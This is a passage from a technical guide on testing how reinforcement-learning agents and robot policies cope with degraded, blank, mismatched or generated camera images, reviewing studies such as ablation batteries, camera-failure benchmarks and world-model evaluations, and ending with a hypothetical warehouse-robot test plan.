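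Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary agents are more robust is too general, though. Under blur in Bank Heist, one adversarially trained agent lost 0.3 per cent of its score, while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent. This fits the explanation, since blur removes fine detail. It also means that neither kind of training makes agents more robust to every change.

Whether everyday image changes or deliberate attacks matter more as tests depends on who can alter the image. If nobody else can reach a robot's camera feed, everyday changes should make up most of the test set. If an outsider could write to the feed, the test set also needs attacks. A good score on one kind of test can't replace testing on the other.

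## Using noise, blank and mismatched images

A tester can also remove all the useful information from an image or replace it with information from elsewhere. Researchers call several such inputs "noise", but these inputs test different things.

| Input | Question it answers | What no result on it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to a readable frame | How much sensor noise can the agent take before it plays worse? | how it handles other damage, such as blur |
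| Noise confined to the background | Can it ignore pixels that don't matter? | whether it copes with noise over the pit or the coin |
| A whole frame of random pixels (static) | What does it do with a strong but meaningless signal? | its skill, or which goal it pursues |
| A blank frame, all grey or all black | What does it do with no signal? | whether it uses the details of real frames |
| A real frame from another moment | Does its action depend on this frame, or would any ordinary frame do? | which part of the frame matters |
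| A missing camera | Can it finish with its other inputs? | what it would do if the camera sent a false picture |
| Noise correlated over time | Can it, or its monitor, cope with a fault that persists? | what it does when the image disappears completely |

### Noise on a frame that is still readable

Agents can be hard to rank by their robustness to noise. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) added increasingly strong random noise to the frames seen by agents trained with seven algorithms. Agents from algorithms that search directly for a policy lost a smaller share of their noise-free scores than agents that estimate values, but the value-based agents had higher scores without noise. If noise cuts one agent from 1,000 points to 600 and another from 400 to 320, the second keeps a larger share of its score but still plays much worse, so a report should give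 both the raw scores and the share kept.

Moderate noise is often harmless. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Using a Low-Dimensional Observation Filter* (2022), a driving agent in a video game earned about the same reward when black and white specks were added at noise levels of 0.4 and 1 per cent, but less at 10 and 25 per cent. In *RobustVLA* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues found that image noise harmed the robustness of robot policies trained by imitation only when it was strong. Noise confined to the background can do far more damage, as it did to the KAGE-Bench agents trained on plain black backgrounds.

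Noise can also be intermittent. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, gave every observation a fixed chance of interference, which could be random noise, a black-out, a frozen frame or an adversarial change. Ordinary DQN agents couldn't handle a 20 per cent chance, even though they had trained with the interference. In a pole-balancing task that supplies measurements instead of images, when random noise affected 10 per cent of observations, the agent chose the same action as it would have on the clean input 82 per cent of the time. This may be partly because a bad observation stays in the agent's recent history. For an agent that takes four frames at once, altering 10 per cent of frames affects 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, of its inputs.

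Robustness to one kind of noise did not carry over fully to another. A more robust agent trained with random noise scored 195 under that noise, enough to solve the task, but 154 under adversarial changes and 96 when either could occur.

### Is a frame of static worth showing?

*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues against using noise to test anomaly detectors, because noise is easy to simulate and detecting it is an ordinary pattern-recognition problem that has little to do with acting over time. Müller, Illium and colleagues prefer anomalies that belong to the environment, such as road workers or traffic signs that the agent never met in training. Static is an extreme case of easily detected noise, because a few lines of code can find it by comparing neighbouring pixels.

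Static is also a problem as a test of the agent itself, because no action is correct. There is no reason to pass an agent that stands still and fail one that runs to the right.

Static is still useful, but not as a test of skill. If an agent's action probabilities are the same on static as on every frame of ordinary play, the agent is ignoring the image. A tester can check this in minutes. Static also shows what the agent does by default, which matters for a robot whose camera might fail. Real faults may look different, though. Yang and colleagues link black frames to overheated hardware and frozen frames to slow connections, so black and frozen frames are probably better for simulating a camera failure.

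Müller and colleagues' objection is convincing for detectors, but it doesn't rule out static as a control. The tester should show static to every agent, report the default action, and leave the result out of any average score. A changed action proves much less than an unchanged one, because an agent may respond to static and still ignore everything that matters in real frames.

Testers should show the agent both random noise and plain grey images. In the network's first layer, a unit that averages brightness over an 8 by 8 patch gives nearly the same output for both, while a unit that detects edges responds only to the noise.

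### The input-ablation battery

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, developed the most complete set of such controls. They tested vision-language models, which are general models trained on pictures and text, as drivers. In the main test, a model receives an overhead view of a road and a written prompt, and answers STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT or RIGHT. The prompt stays the same in all eight conditions.

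| Condition | Image | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real | the true frame | reference for the others |
| Repeat | the true frame again | how much answers vary by themselves |
| Blank | uniform mid-grey | whether the model reads the image at all |
| Noise | random colours | whether any content matters |
| Shuffled | another frame from the same scenario | whether this frame matters |
| Cross-scenario | a frame from another scenario | whether the kind of scene matters |
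| Text only | none | whether the prompt is enough |
| Mirrored | the frame flipped across the road | whether LEFT and RIGHT swap |

The simplest score is the share of frames on which the action changes when the image goes blank,

IDI = 1 − agreement(real, blank).

Some models give different answers to the same image, so de Curtò and colleagues subtract the noise floor s, the share of frames on which this happens. They treat an IDI of at most 1.5 times s as uninformative.

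Even the corrected score can be low when a model uses the image, because the model may often choose the same action it would choose on a blank frame. An artificial policy that used the pixels had an IDI of only 0.083. The main test therefore compares how often each action occurs under each condition, using a chi-squared test and Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1. The artificial policy had a V of 0.61. The researchers also correct for the number of models compared, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes because successive frames are similar.

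Two further tests check whether the action depends on the distance to the vehicle ahead. One checks whether actions differ when an obstacle is within 18 metres. The other measures how many bits of information the action carries about the distance and compares this with the result after random reshuffling. To pass, a model must show a relationship on both tests and brake at shorter distances than those at which it proceeds.

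Here are the results for four large models on 144 frames.

| Model | Disagrees with itself | Same action on blank | Same action, other scenario | Bits about distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2% | 40% | 33% | 0.41 |
| Cosmos3 | 13% | 22% | 48% | 0.20 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.03 |
| Kimi-K3 | 79% | 23% | 21% | 0.12 |

MiniCPM changed its action on every blank frame, the best possible score on that test, so a tester who used only blank frames would have ranked it first. But it answered SLOW on 142 of the 144 real frames and STOP whenever the road was missing, so it distinguished almost nothing except whether a road was present.

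Qwen2.5 stopped on every blank frame, every noise frame and every prompt without an image. Its action matched the one it chose for the real frame 40 per cent of the time only because it also stopped on 57 of the 144 real frames. De Curtò and colleagues find it notable that a different scene changed its action more often than no scene did, but the frequencies of its actions explain this. On the real frames it answered STOP 57 times, LEFT 50 times and SLOW 37 times, so it would give the same answer to two unrelated frames about 34 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent observed with mismatched scenes. Agreement should always be compared with the level expected by chance.

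Kimi-K3 gave the same answer to identical images only 21 per cent of the time, which makes it unfit for driving. De Curtò and colleagues also class it as random with respect to the image, but this may be too harsh. The model already disagreed with itself 79 per cent of the time on identical images, and picking evenly at random among five actions would give 80 per cent, so a blank frame could hardly increase the disagreement. The mix of actions also changed between conditions in the chi-squared test, a result that random answers alone would hardly ever produce.

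### Mirrored roads and refusals

The mirrored frames revealed a failure that the distance tests did not show. Qwen2.5's median distance was 5 metres for STOP, 27 for SLOW and 33 for LEFT. When the researchers flipped the 50 frames that had produced LEFT, it answered SLOW 25 times, LEFT 24 times and STOP once, but never RIGHT. LEFT seems to have meant that the road was clear. Cosmos3 had answered LEFT or RIGHT on 13 frames, and it did not swap direction on any of them when they were flipped.

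The direction of the flip must suit the camera view. Traffic on this road moves horizontally across the image, and a horizontal flip would have reversed its direction, so the researchers flipped the image vertically.

Models that answer in text can also fail to give an action, by refusing or by producing something the software can't read. One model did this on 54 of 144 blank frames but on only 1 real frame. Counting unusable answers as a sixth action gave a V of 0.46, which made the model appear to use the image. Among the answers that contained an action, V was 0, so the blank frame changed whether the model answered but not how it drove.

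A refusal may be the best response to a blank frame, so testers should score refusals separately. A refusal shouldn't count as evidence that the model steers by what is on the road. If safety software replaces a missing answer with SLOW, as it did in some of these tests, the caution comes from the software rather than the model. The same applies when a separate monitor stops a robot. Testers should record both what the policy chose and what the machine did.

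### When the best driver ignores the road

De Curtò and colleagues also tested simple driving policies in the simulator. A policy that always answered SLOW drove 514 metres on average and crashed in 3 per cent of episodes. A scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other vehicles drove 444 metres and crashed in 38 per cent. The researchers call the script a weak reference because it drives straight at high speed by default. Still, the result shows that a model can do well in this simulator without using its camera, as did several models that gave nearly the same answer every time.

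In an exploratory experiment, the model Gemma 4 chose a general intention every second, and a conventional planner worked out the movements. The planner received the true positions of obstacles, so no vehicle crashed in any of the 25 test worlds.

| Source of intentions | Goals reached, of 25 | Share of steps with STOP |
|---|---|---|
| None, planner alone | 23 | 0% |
| Random | 14 | 21% |
| Gemma 4, real images | 8 | 82% |
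| Gemma 4, mirrored images | 8 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, blank images | 0 | 100% |

The model answered STOP on all 5,000 steps with blank images, but also on 82 per cent of steps with real images, so its answers to blank images are weak evidence of caution. The image had some effect on its answers, but not a useful one, since random intentions reached more goals. Always answering LEFT reached 24 goals.

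A failure like this could also mean that the pictures lacked the information needed. In a related experiment with six smaller models and the view from above, the researchers ruled this out with a simple image-reading program, which measured the distance ahead to within 9 centimetres on average. None of the six models passed the tests for both distance and direction, but they still provided some useful information. When two of them voted on whether a hazard was close, using both the original and the mirrored frame, they reached 95 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hazardous frames and on safe ones) on frames not used in the selection.

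Adding example answers to the prompt raised the share of Qwen2.5's most common action from 37 to 96 per cent, so a failure under one prompt doesn't prove that a model can't use the image.

### What carries over to agents trained by reward

None of these models was trained on the driving task, so their failure rates and their tendency to stop don't carry over to an agent trained on its own task. A general model may have learned from text that drivers should stop when they can't see. CoinRun training gives an agent no reason to learn this, so the agent may run right on a blank frame, particularly if its output falls back to something like its average behaviour.

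The conditions carry over, with some changes. A PPO agent samples its actions, but the tester can read its action probabilities directly. If the network has no memory or internal randomness, the same frame always produces the same probabilities, so the noise floor for single images is zero. Whole episodes still need repeats because sampling can change the outcome. If the agent takes four frames as input, the tester has to swap all four at once. CoinRun's speed squares also need care, because a blank frame erases them along with the scene.

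### Images that contradict another input

A mismatched image can show which of two sources an agent follows. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy trained by imitation on short movements, such as raising or lowering the gripper. They changed only the image and kept the instruction and the robot's own position readings fixed. Each condition had 100 cases.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstrated movement |
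|---|---|---|
| Normally paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| Same scene, but not paired with the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From the opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, so 1 means they have the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Choosing between the two directions at random would give 50 per cent in the middle column. With an image from the opposite movement, the robot went against its instruction in 65 cases out of 100, which suggests that the image often overrode the instruction.

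The result for removed images is harder to interpret. The policy had always trained with images, so it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar, even if it had learned what the words meant. An image from the opposite movement avoids this problem because it is an ordinary frame, but it contradicts the robot's position readings, a combination that training would not have produced either.

Testers can put the noise in the instruction instead. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. The image was evidently enough to trigger the movement, though the missing bottle showed that the robot can respond to a scene without checking what is in it.

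### Cameras that fail partway through

Showing a blank frame from the first step tests an agent that has never seen the scene, but cameras usually fail after the agent has seen it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced MAIL-Bench to test these later failures on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 scenes per task. They first ran each policy with all its cameras. In the scenes it solved, they ran it again from the same start, then removed the wrist camera, the cameras that view the whole scene, or all of them after 30, 45 or 60 per cent of the time the first run had taken. The cameras stayed off until the end of the run.

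The score is the share of scenes solved with all cameras that the policy still solves, so failures that would have happened anyway don't make a weak policy look fragile. However, the published averages count a task as zero if the policy never solved it with all cameras. This affected three tasks for the model π0.5, which the table below leaves out.

| Cameras lost | π0.5, lost at 30% | π0.5, lost at 60% | GR00T N1.5, lost at 30% | GR00T N1.5, lost at 60% |
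|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 20% | 37% | 17% | 38% |
| Whole-scene views | 41% | 57% | 25% | 41% |
| All | 5% | 21% | 5% | 12% |

Losing the wrist camera was usually worse than losing the wider views, but this depended on the task. With the wider views gone from the 30 per cent point, π0.5 still turned on the tap in all 30 scenes it had solved, but without the wrist camera it failed in all 30. For closing a fridge, the wider views mattered more.

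With no cameras after the 60 per cent point, π0.5 still closed the fridge in 57 per cent of its solved scenes. The arm may already have been pushing the door by then, so this doesn't show that π0.5 wasn't using the images earlier.

MAIL-Bench lacks a control run that discards the policy's planned movements but keeps every camera working. When a camera fails, the benchmark also discards these movements and makes the policy plan new ones. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, so new plans could fail even with every camera working. The perfect result with the tap shows that this doesn't always happen, but the control would measure the effect of replanning alone.

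When a camera fails, Jiang and colleagues send no image from it. Many game agents can't accept a missing image because their networks need a number for every pixel, so the tester has to substitute a black image, a grey image or the last frame received, and should report which one was used. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoided this problem by using driving agents trained by reinforcement learning that had several sensors. They disabled up to five sensors without telling the agent, and their method kept rewards high by identifying which sensors to ignore.

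The tester should also find out whether the task needs vision, by training another agent without a camera. Blanking a trained agent's camera shows only how much that agent depends on it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), agents trained with no camera reached their goals 95 per cent of the time in new buildings by sensing their own movement and remembering it. Similar agents without memory almost always failed. In *Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired* (2019), by contrast, an agent trained without images did worse than a random walk, while all the models with images succeeded more than 55 per cent of the time.

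Continuing to act may be the right response to a short outage if the agent could still finish. Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023), in *Lights out*, point out that a broken light bulb changes what the agent sees but not which action is best. They trained DQN agents to keep acting until they could see again, and the agents coped with blind periods longer than those in training.

### Noise that persists

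Most tests sample new noise at every step. *MEMBOT* (2025) criticises earlier work for leaving out sensor failures that persist over time. If each frame independently has a 20 per cent chance of being black, the chance that the next ten are all black is about one in ten million. A single 100-step outage in a 500-step episode also blacks out 20 per cent of frames, but the agent has to act without visual input for 100 steps in a row.

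Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a lens, which causes the same error again and again. They model such faults with

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a fresh random error and φ sets how much of the previous noise remains. With φ = 0 the noise is independent, and with φ = 0.95 it drifts slowly. They also used noise that depends on its value two steps earlier. In each episode, uncorrelated noise became correlated partway through, with no change in its overall strength. Anyone who copies this test has to scale down the fresh errors, because at φ = 0.95 the formula otherwise makes the noise about 3.2 times as strong.

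A detector based on next-state prediction error had an average AUC of only 0.59 on this noise. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, which looks for patterns over ten steps, scored between 0.71 and 0.99 on two of the three tasks, but only about 0.6 on a robot arm when the noise was correlated over two steps. Next-state prediction was much better at detecting severe changes in how a system moved, so a robot may need both detectors.

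These agents learned from reward, but their inputs were measurements rather than images. The experiment also tested the detectors and did not measure how much the change in correlation harmed the agents. Persistent noise is still worth trying on a pixel-based agent, because a network that averages its last four frames would halve independent noise but reduce noise with φ = 0.95 by only about 3 per cent.

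### A minimal set of controls

For most pixel-based agents, six controls are enough to start with:

1. Repeat the same frames, or compare action probabilities directly, and repeat whole episodes with different random seeds.
2. Show plain grey and static, and record the default action.
3. Swap in real frames from moments that call for a different action, and compare the agreement with chance.
4. Mirror the scene and render it again, with the speed squares correct.
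5. Add noise to readable frames at several strengths, first fresh at every step and then persistent at the same strength. Include one continuous outage of a realistic length.
6. Run every constant policy on the same levels.

| Pattern of results | Likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Same action probabilities on play, grey and static | The agent ignores the image | Compare its score with the best constant policy |
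| Grey and static change the action, but swapped real frames don't | It detects an ordinary frame but not what is in it | Move or remove objects one at a time |
| Swapped frames change the action, but mirroring doesn't reverse its direction | It uses some content, but may not use left and right | Check whether training included both directions |
| Repeats differ as much as swaps do | The test can't separate image use from randomness | Compare action frequencies over many more runs |
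| High success with the image blank throughout | Other inputs, memory or a fixed routine are enough | Remove the other inputs, and train an agent without a camera |
| Fresh noise is harmless but persistent noise isn't | The agent may be averaging over frames | Vary how long the fault lasts |
| Harmful default action on grey or static | A camera fault could be dangerous | Add a fallback and test it during an outage |

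## Using generated images and automated search, and rejecting invalid inputs

Most of the tests so far require an editable game or simulator, or a robot whose surroundings the tester can rearrange. A tester who has only recorded frames can instead use a generative model, which learns from existing images to produce new ones, including situations that nobody recorded. But the model has no collision rules or physics to keep it from generating impossible situations, so the tester has to check its output.

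### Searching for frames that an agent rates as dangerous

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a model of game frames and then searched it for frames on which a trained agent expects trouble. They first let the agent play, with one action in ten chosen at random, and recorded 10,000 frames. On these they trained an autoencoder that compresses each frame s into a code of 100 numbers. Training minimised

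L(s) = L_p(s) + ηL_a(s) + λKL(s).

L_p is the reconstruction error, with more weight on pixels that strongly affect the agent's output. L_a is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the real frame and on the reconstruction. The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random sample from it decodes into a plausible frame.

The extra terms keep small objects, such as the ball in Pong, from vanishing. To measure this, Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play while it saw only reconstructed frames. In Pong it averaged 14 points, the same as with real frames, whereas an ordinary autoencoder reduced its score to −8. In Q\*bert it scored 31, compared with 64 with real frames, so the reconstructions still lacked something the agent needed. Playing from reconstructions is a good check on any generator, but it can't reveal the loss of objects that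 the agent ignores. If a CoinRun agent ignores the coin, the weighting does little to make the model draw it, and the agent would score just as well without it.

The search starts from a random code, decodes it, shows the frame to the agent and adjusts the code by gradient descent to minimise

E = T + αR,

where T is a target that the tester chooses and R grows as the code moves away from the standard normal distribution. To find danger, the target is the agent's highest action value, so the search looks for frames in which even the best action has a low value. To find critical moments, the search widens the gap between the highest and lowest action values. It can also raise the value of one chosen action, such as braking. Because gradient descent needs a smooth function, the researchers replaced the highest of the values qᵢ with

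Σᵢ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(βqᵢ).

For the values 10, 2 and −6 with β = 1, this gives 9.997.

The researchers applied the method to 50 Atari games. The images were mostly readable, and many showed sensible results, such as enemies closing in from both sides in a fighting game. Searching over raw pixels instead produced images far from any valid game frame, even with the usual techniques for keeping images natural.

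In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The researchers searched for frames in which the agent favoured a particular action, and whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed hardly any oxygen left. Only moving up makes sense in those frames, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. When they ran the agent in the real game, it died mainly from suffocation.

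They also tested a driving agent that received maps labelling each pixel as road, car, person and so on, instead of camera images. In training, pedestrians crossed carefully. When the researchers searched for frames with low expected return, the 16 samples showed cars and red lights but no imminent collision with a person. They concluded that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision is. However, the generator had learned from the same careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to generate one in front of the car. Running the agent among simulated pedestrians who looked at their phones confirmed the flaw, because the agent hit them.

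A search based on the agent's own value estimates can miss the worst cases. The Amidar agent's estimates were always too high in edited states, and a search for low estimates would miss a deadly state that the agent rates highly. Testers who can run the environment should therefore also search for states that lead to low measured reward.

### Editing a robot's photographs

Image editors that follow written instructions can alter photographs of real scenes, which have no drawing code to change. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used one to predict a robot's failures before running it in the changed conditions. They studied two policies trained by imitation to pick up objects, each of which succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions.

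They considered twelve changes, including coloured lighting, a new table background, a bin among the objects and a person standing nearby. For each photograph, the editor produced four altered versions, and a vision-language model chose the best or rejected all four. This gave 100 edited images for each change, all from the first moment of an episode.

The researchers then measured how far each edited image was from ordinary ones in the policy's internal features. They set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it roughly matched the ordinary failure rate of 35 per cent. They predicted that the new failure rate would equal the share of edited images above that threshold. For example, if 80 of the 100 edited images exceed it, the predicted failure rate is 80 per cent and the predicted success rate is 20 per cent.

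In more than 500 trials on the real robot, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do far more harm than having a person nearby. The height change cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while the person made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues say that noise roughly explains errors of this size, because each real success rate came from only about 20 trials. But with 20 trials, noise alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09, which could account for most of the smaller error but only half of the larger one.

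The edits had visible flaws. Changing the lighting left the shadows unchanged, and an object added to both camera views was inconsistent in shape and position. Photographs of the real changed scenes still gave no better predictions (errors of 0.20 and 0.21), but there were only about 20 of them per change. The assumption that unfamiliar images lead to failure may be a greater weakness. It worked fairly well for these twelve changes, but a method that relies on it would miss an agent that runs confidently past a moved coin, and can't predict the effect of anything invisible, such as a heavier object.

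### Letting the policy act in a generated video

A single edited image doesn't show what happens after the robot moves. A video world model predicts the next camera frames from earlier frames and the robot's movements, so a policy can act in it step by step, as it would in a simulator.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a robot with two arms and four cameras. It compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy, again trained on demonstrations. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. In ordinary scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

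For unfamiliar scenes, they edited the overhead camera's view and used another version of Veo to generate the other three views. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would harm performance the least, the cloth more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though the predictions were again too low. The videos also helped explain failures, such as when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl and reached for a familiar banana instead.

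The researchers also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They paired generated scenes with instructions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out any pair that lacked a hazard, was unambiguous, or could be judged safe or unsafe from the image or the instruction alone. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props.

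Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, automated the scoring as well. A vision-language model watched each 30-second video and rated the robot's progress from 0 to 5. The researchers ran eight policies from the opening images of real trials and compared the scores with a public leaderboard based on those trials. The correlation was 0.989 for the scores and 0.970 for the rankings.

They then edited 175 of the opening images to show eight places where testing would be difficult, such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. People removed the invalid images, leaving 746. If the researchers made one edit per image and place, people rejected 654 of 1,400, or nearly half.

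The policies' scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before they are used in such places. But nobody ran the robots there, so the comparison shows only that policies that did well in ordinary rooms also did well in the edited scenes. A simulator in which the surroundings had no effect on the policies would also give a very high correlation, and an accurate one should give a lower correlation if a mine tunnel affects some policies more than others.

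### Why a correct ranking can come with a wrong success rate

Suppose three policies succeed in 90, 60 and 30 per cent of real attempts, and a world model predicts 45, 30 and 15 per cent. The predicted and real rates correlate perfectly, as do their rankings, but every prediction is half the true value. These predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy, but not for deciding whether it meets a requirement of 80 per cent.

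The error can also differ between policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) introduced the system now known as WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* and compared it with the LIBERO simulator. They tested the robot policy OpenVLA with and without random noise added to its actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
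| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model had trained partly on OpenVLA's own attempts, and it underestimated the normal policy's success. With noisy, unfamiliar actions, it tended to predict successes that did not happen. It preserved the ranking within each group, as Quevedo and colleagues stress, but not across the groups. The normal policy's success rate averages about 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model, while the policy with the least added noise gets 0.09 and 0.50. These estimates are rough, but they give no reason to choose the normal policy over the noisy one.

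This bias matters especially for out-of-distribution tests, because a strange image may lead a policy to take strange actions. The world model may then overestimate the policy's success just when the policy has stopped working.

Automated judges add errors of their own. When Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 videos by hand, the automated scores were about one point higher than the human scores on the six-level scale. The judge sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. A tester who needs a success rate therefore has to run some real trials under the changed conditions to measure the combined error of the model and the judge.

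### How many generated inputs are valid?

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) counts an image for a classifier as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the permitted labels. The image doesn't have to look realistic, since an obviously altered picture of a dog may still be recognisable as a dog. For an agent, a valid image must show a situation that could occur in the task and remain readable.

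In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three programs that generate test images for classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. On average, 42 per cent of the generated images were invalid, and for one program all of them were. Invalid images also inflated a common measure of how thorough tests are, the share of a network's units that they activate. In one case, adding invalid images raised this share from 69 to 81 per cent.

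However, no person judged these images. Dola and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the classifier's training images and called an image invalid if the autoencoder assigned it too low a probability. They also built this filter into the search, which then produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits as before. All the resulting images necessarily passed the filter, because the search kept only images that did.

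Riccio and Tonella compared this filter and a similar one, SelfOracle, with the judgements of 220 people. Two people judged each image, and the researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed. On average, the filters accepted 84 per cent of images and agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, but some results were far from these averages.

| How the generator works | Images | Dola filter accepts | SelfOracle accepts | People accept | Valid images that keep their label |
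|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes brightness or patches of pixels | handwritten digits | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Redraws digits from their outlines | house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Alters the code of a generative model | house numbers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Alters the code of a generative model | everyday photographs | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

In the top row, the two people agreed on 93 digits. They could read 75 of them, but the Dola filter rejected 65 of these, mostly because the background was no longer pure black. It also accepted all 18 digits that they couldn't read, so it was wrong on 83 of the 93 digits from this generator. Some brightness changes had turned the picture almost entirely white or black, and nearly uniform images are probably easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

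The last column shows that a search can also change the correct label. Every search for misread house numbers started from a picture of a 5. In the third row, people could read 90 per cent of the results as digits, but only 9 per cent of those were still a 5. If the picture has turned into a 1, the classifier is right to answer 1, but an automatic count records an error. An agent's correct action can change in the same way. If a generator fills in a CoinRun pit while repainting the floor, running forward becomes correct, and an agent that does so should not fail the test.

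### How search and filtering distort a test set

Suppose 1 per cent of a generator's images have a flaw, such as a missing pit edge, and the agent fails on 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the valid images. In 10,000 images, the agent will then have 90 failures due to flaws and 99 genuine ones, so nearly half the failures come from 1 per cent of the images.

Automated search makes this worse because it moves towards whatever produces failures. If erasing the edge of a pit reliably makes the agent fall, the search will find ways to erase it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in planning. A planner tends to select situations where a learned model predicts better outcomes than would really occur, so improving the model's average accuracy doesn't prevent large errors in those situations. A search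 for failures instead tends to select situations where the model predicts worse outcomes than would really occur.

One remedy is to search over properties of the scene that have clear limits, rather than over pixels or codes. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that make a robot arm fail, allowing only structurally sound shapes within user-set limits. These shapes also caused failures on a physical robot. They report that after further training with PPO, the policies' performance recovered by up to 60 percentage points without getting worse on ordinary shapes.

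A stricter filter is a less reliable remedy. Any filter fitted to the training images in effect scores novelty, so it rejects inputs for being new, which is why they are worth testing. In CoinRun, it might reject every frame with new artwork but accept one in which the generator has erased a small coin. As the filter was tightened, the remaining images would look more like the training set, and the agent would seem more robust than it is.

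Testers can reduce this problem by fitting the filter to examples from the whole written domain, including the new artwork or lighting they intend to test. They can also compare each image with its original and the requested edit, as Majumdar and colleagues did with a vision-language model. This comparison checks whether the edit changed the right thing, even when the result looks unfamiliar.

### Checking the images

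A practical check has four steps, with the written domain and expected responses already in place.

1. Run an automatic filter to remove clear faults, such as nearly uniform frames, edits that did not happen, and camera views that contradict one another. Set its threshold using hand-labelled examples that include valid but unfamiliar images. Keep the rejected images.
2. Have two people review a random sample of the accepted images and another of the rejected ones, without seeing how the agent responded. If they find no invalid images among 60 accepted ones, the true share is probably below 5 per cent. If they find many valid images among the rejected ones, the filter is discarding useful tests. They should also review every image on which the agent fails, mixed with some on which it succeeds, because flawed images are likely to be concentrated among the failures.
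3. Ask people who know the task which actions would be acceptable in each reviewed image, without showing them the original. If their answer differs from the expected response, drop the image or correct the response before scoring the agent. If they can't tell, the image belongs in a test of cautious behaviour. For agents that take several frames, show the whole stack, and check details that people overlook, such as CoinRun's speed squares.
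4. Recreate the failures in the real environment or a trusted simulator, and run each one several times. Recreate some successes too, because a world model can invent those.

The last step takes the most work, but only the most important failures need it. If a tester recreates 20 failures and 14 recur, the report should give both numbers. When a scene is too dangerous to recreate or can't be reached in the game, the failure remains a lead for further investigation and shouldn't count towards a failure rate.

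## Assembling and scoring a test set: a worked example

Suppose a company wants to test a small robot that drives to a marked shelf in its warehouse. The robot and all figures in this example are hypothetical.

The robot's policy takes the last four colour frames from a forward-facing camera and chooses between driving forward, turning left, turning right, stopping and calling for help. The company trained it with PPO in 2,000 simulated layouts, where it earned a reward for stopping within one metre of the shelf with an orange panel. In 5 per cent of the layouts, no shelf had a panel, and calling for help earned a smaller reward. In the others, the panel was on the last shelf of an aisle. A trip takes about 60 decisions.

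The company wants to claim that the robot stops at the orange panel, wherever the panel is, and hits nothing. The tester defines the domain from that claim.

| Entry | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Orange panel | last shelf of an aisle, or absent | any shelf, or absent |
| Obstacles | none | pallets that stick out, forklifts |
| Brightness | 1 | 0.5 to 1.2, from a month of recordings |
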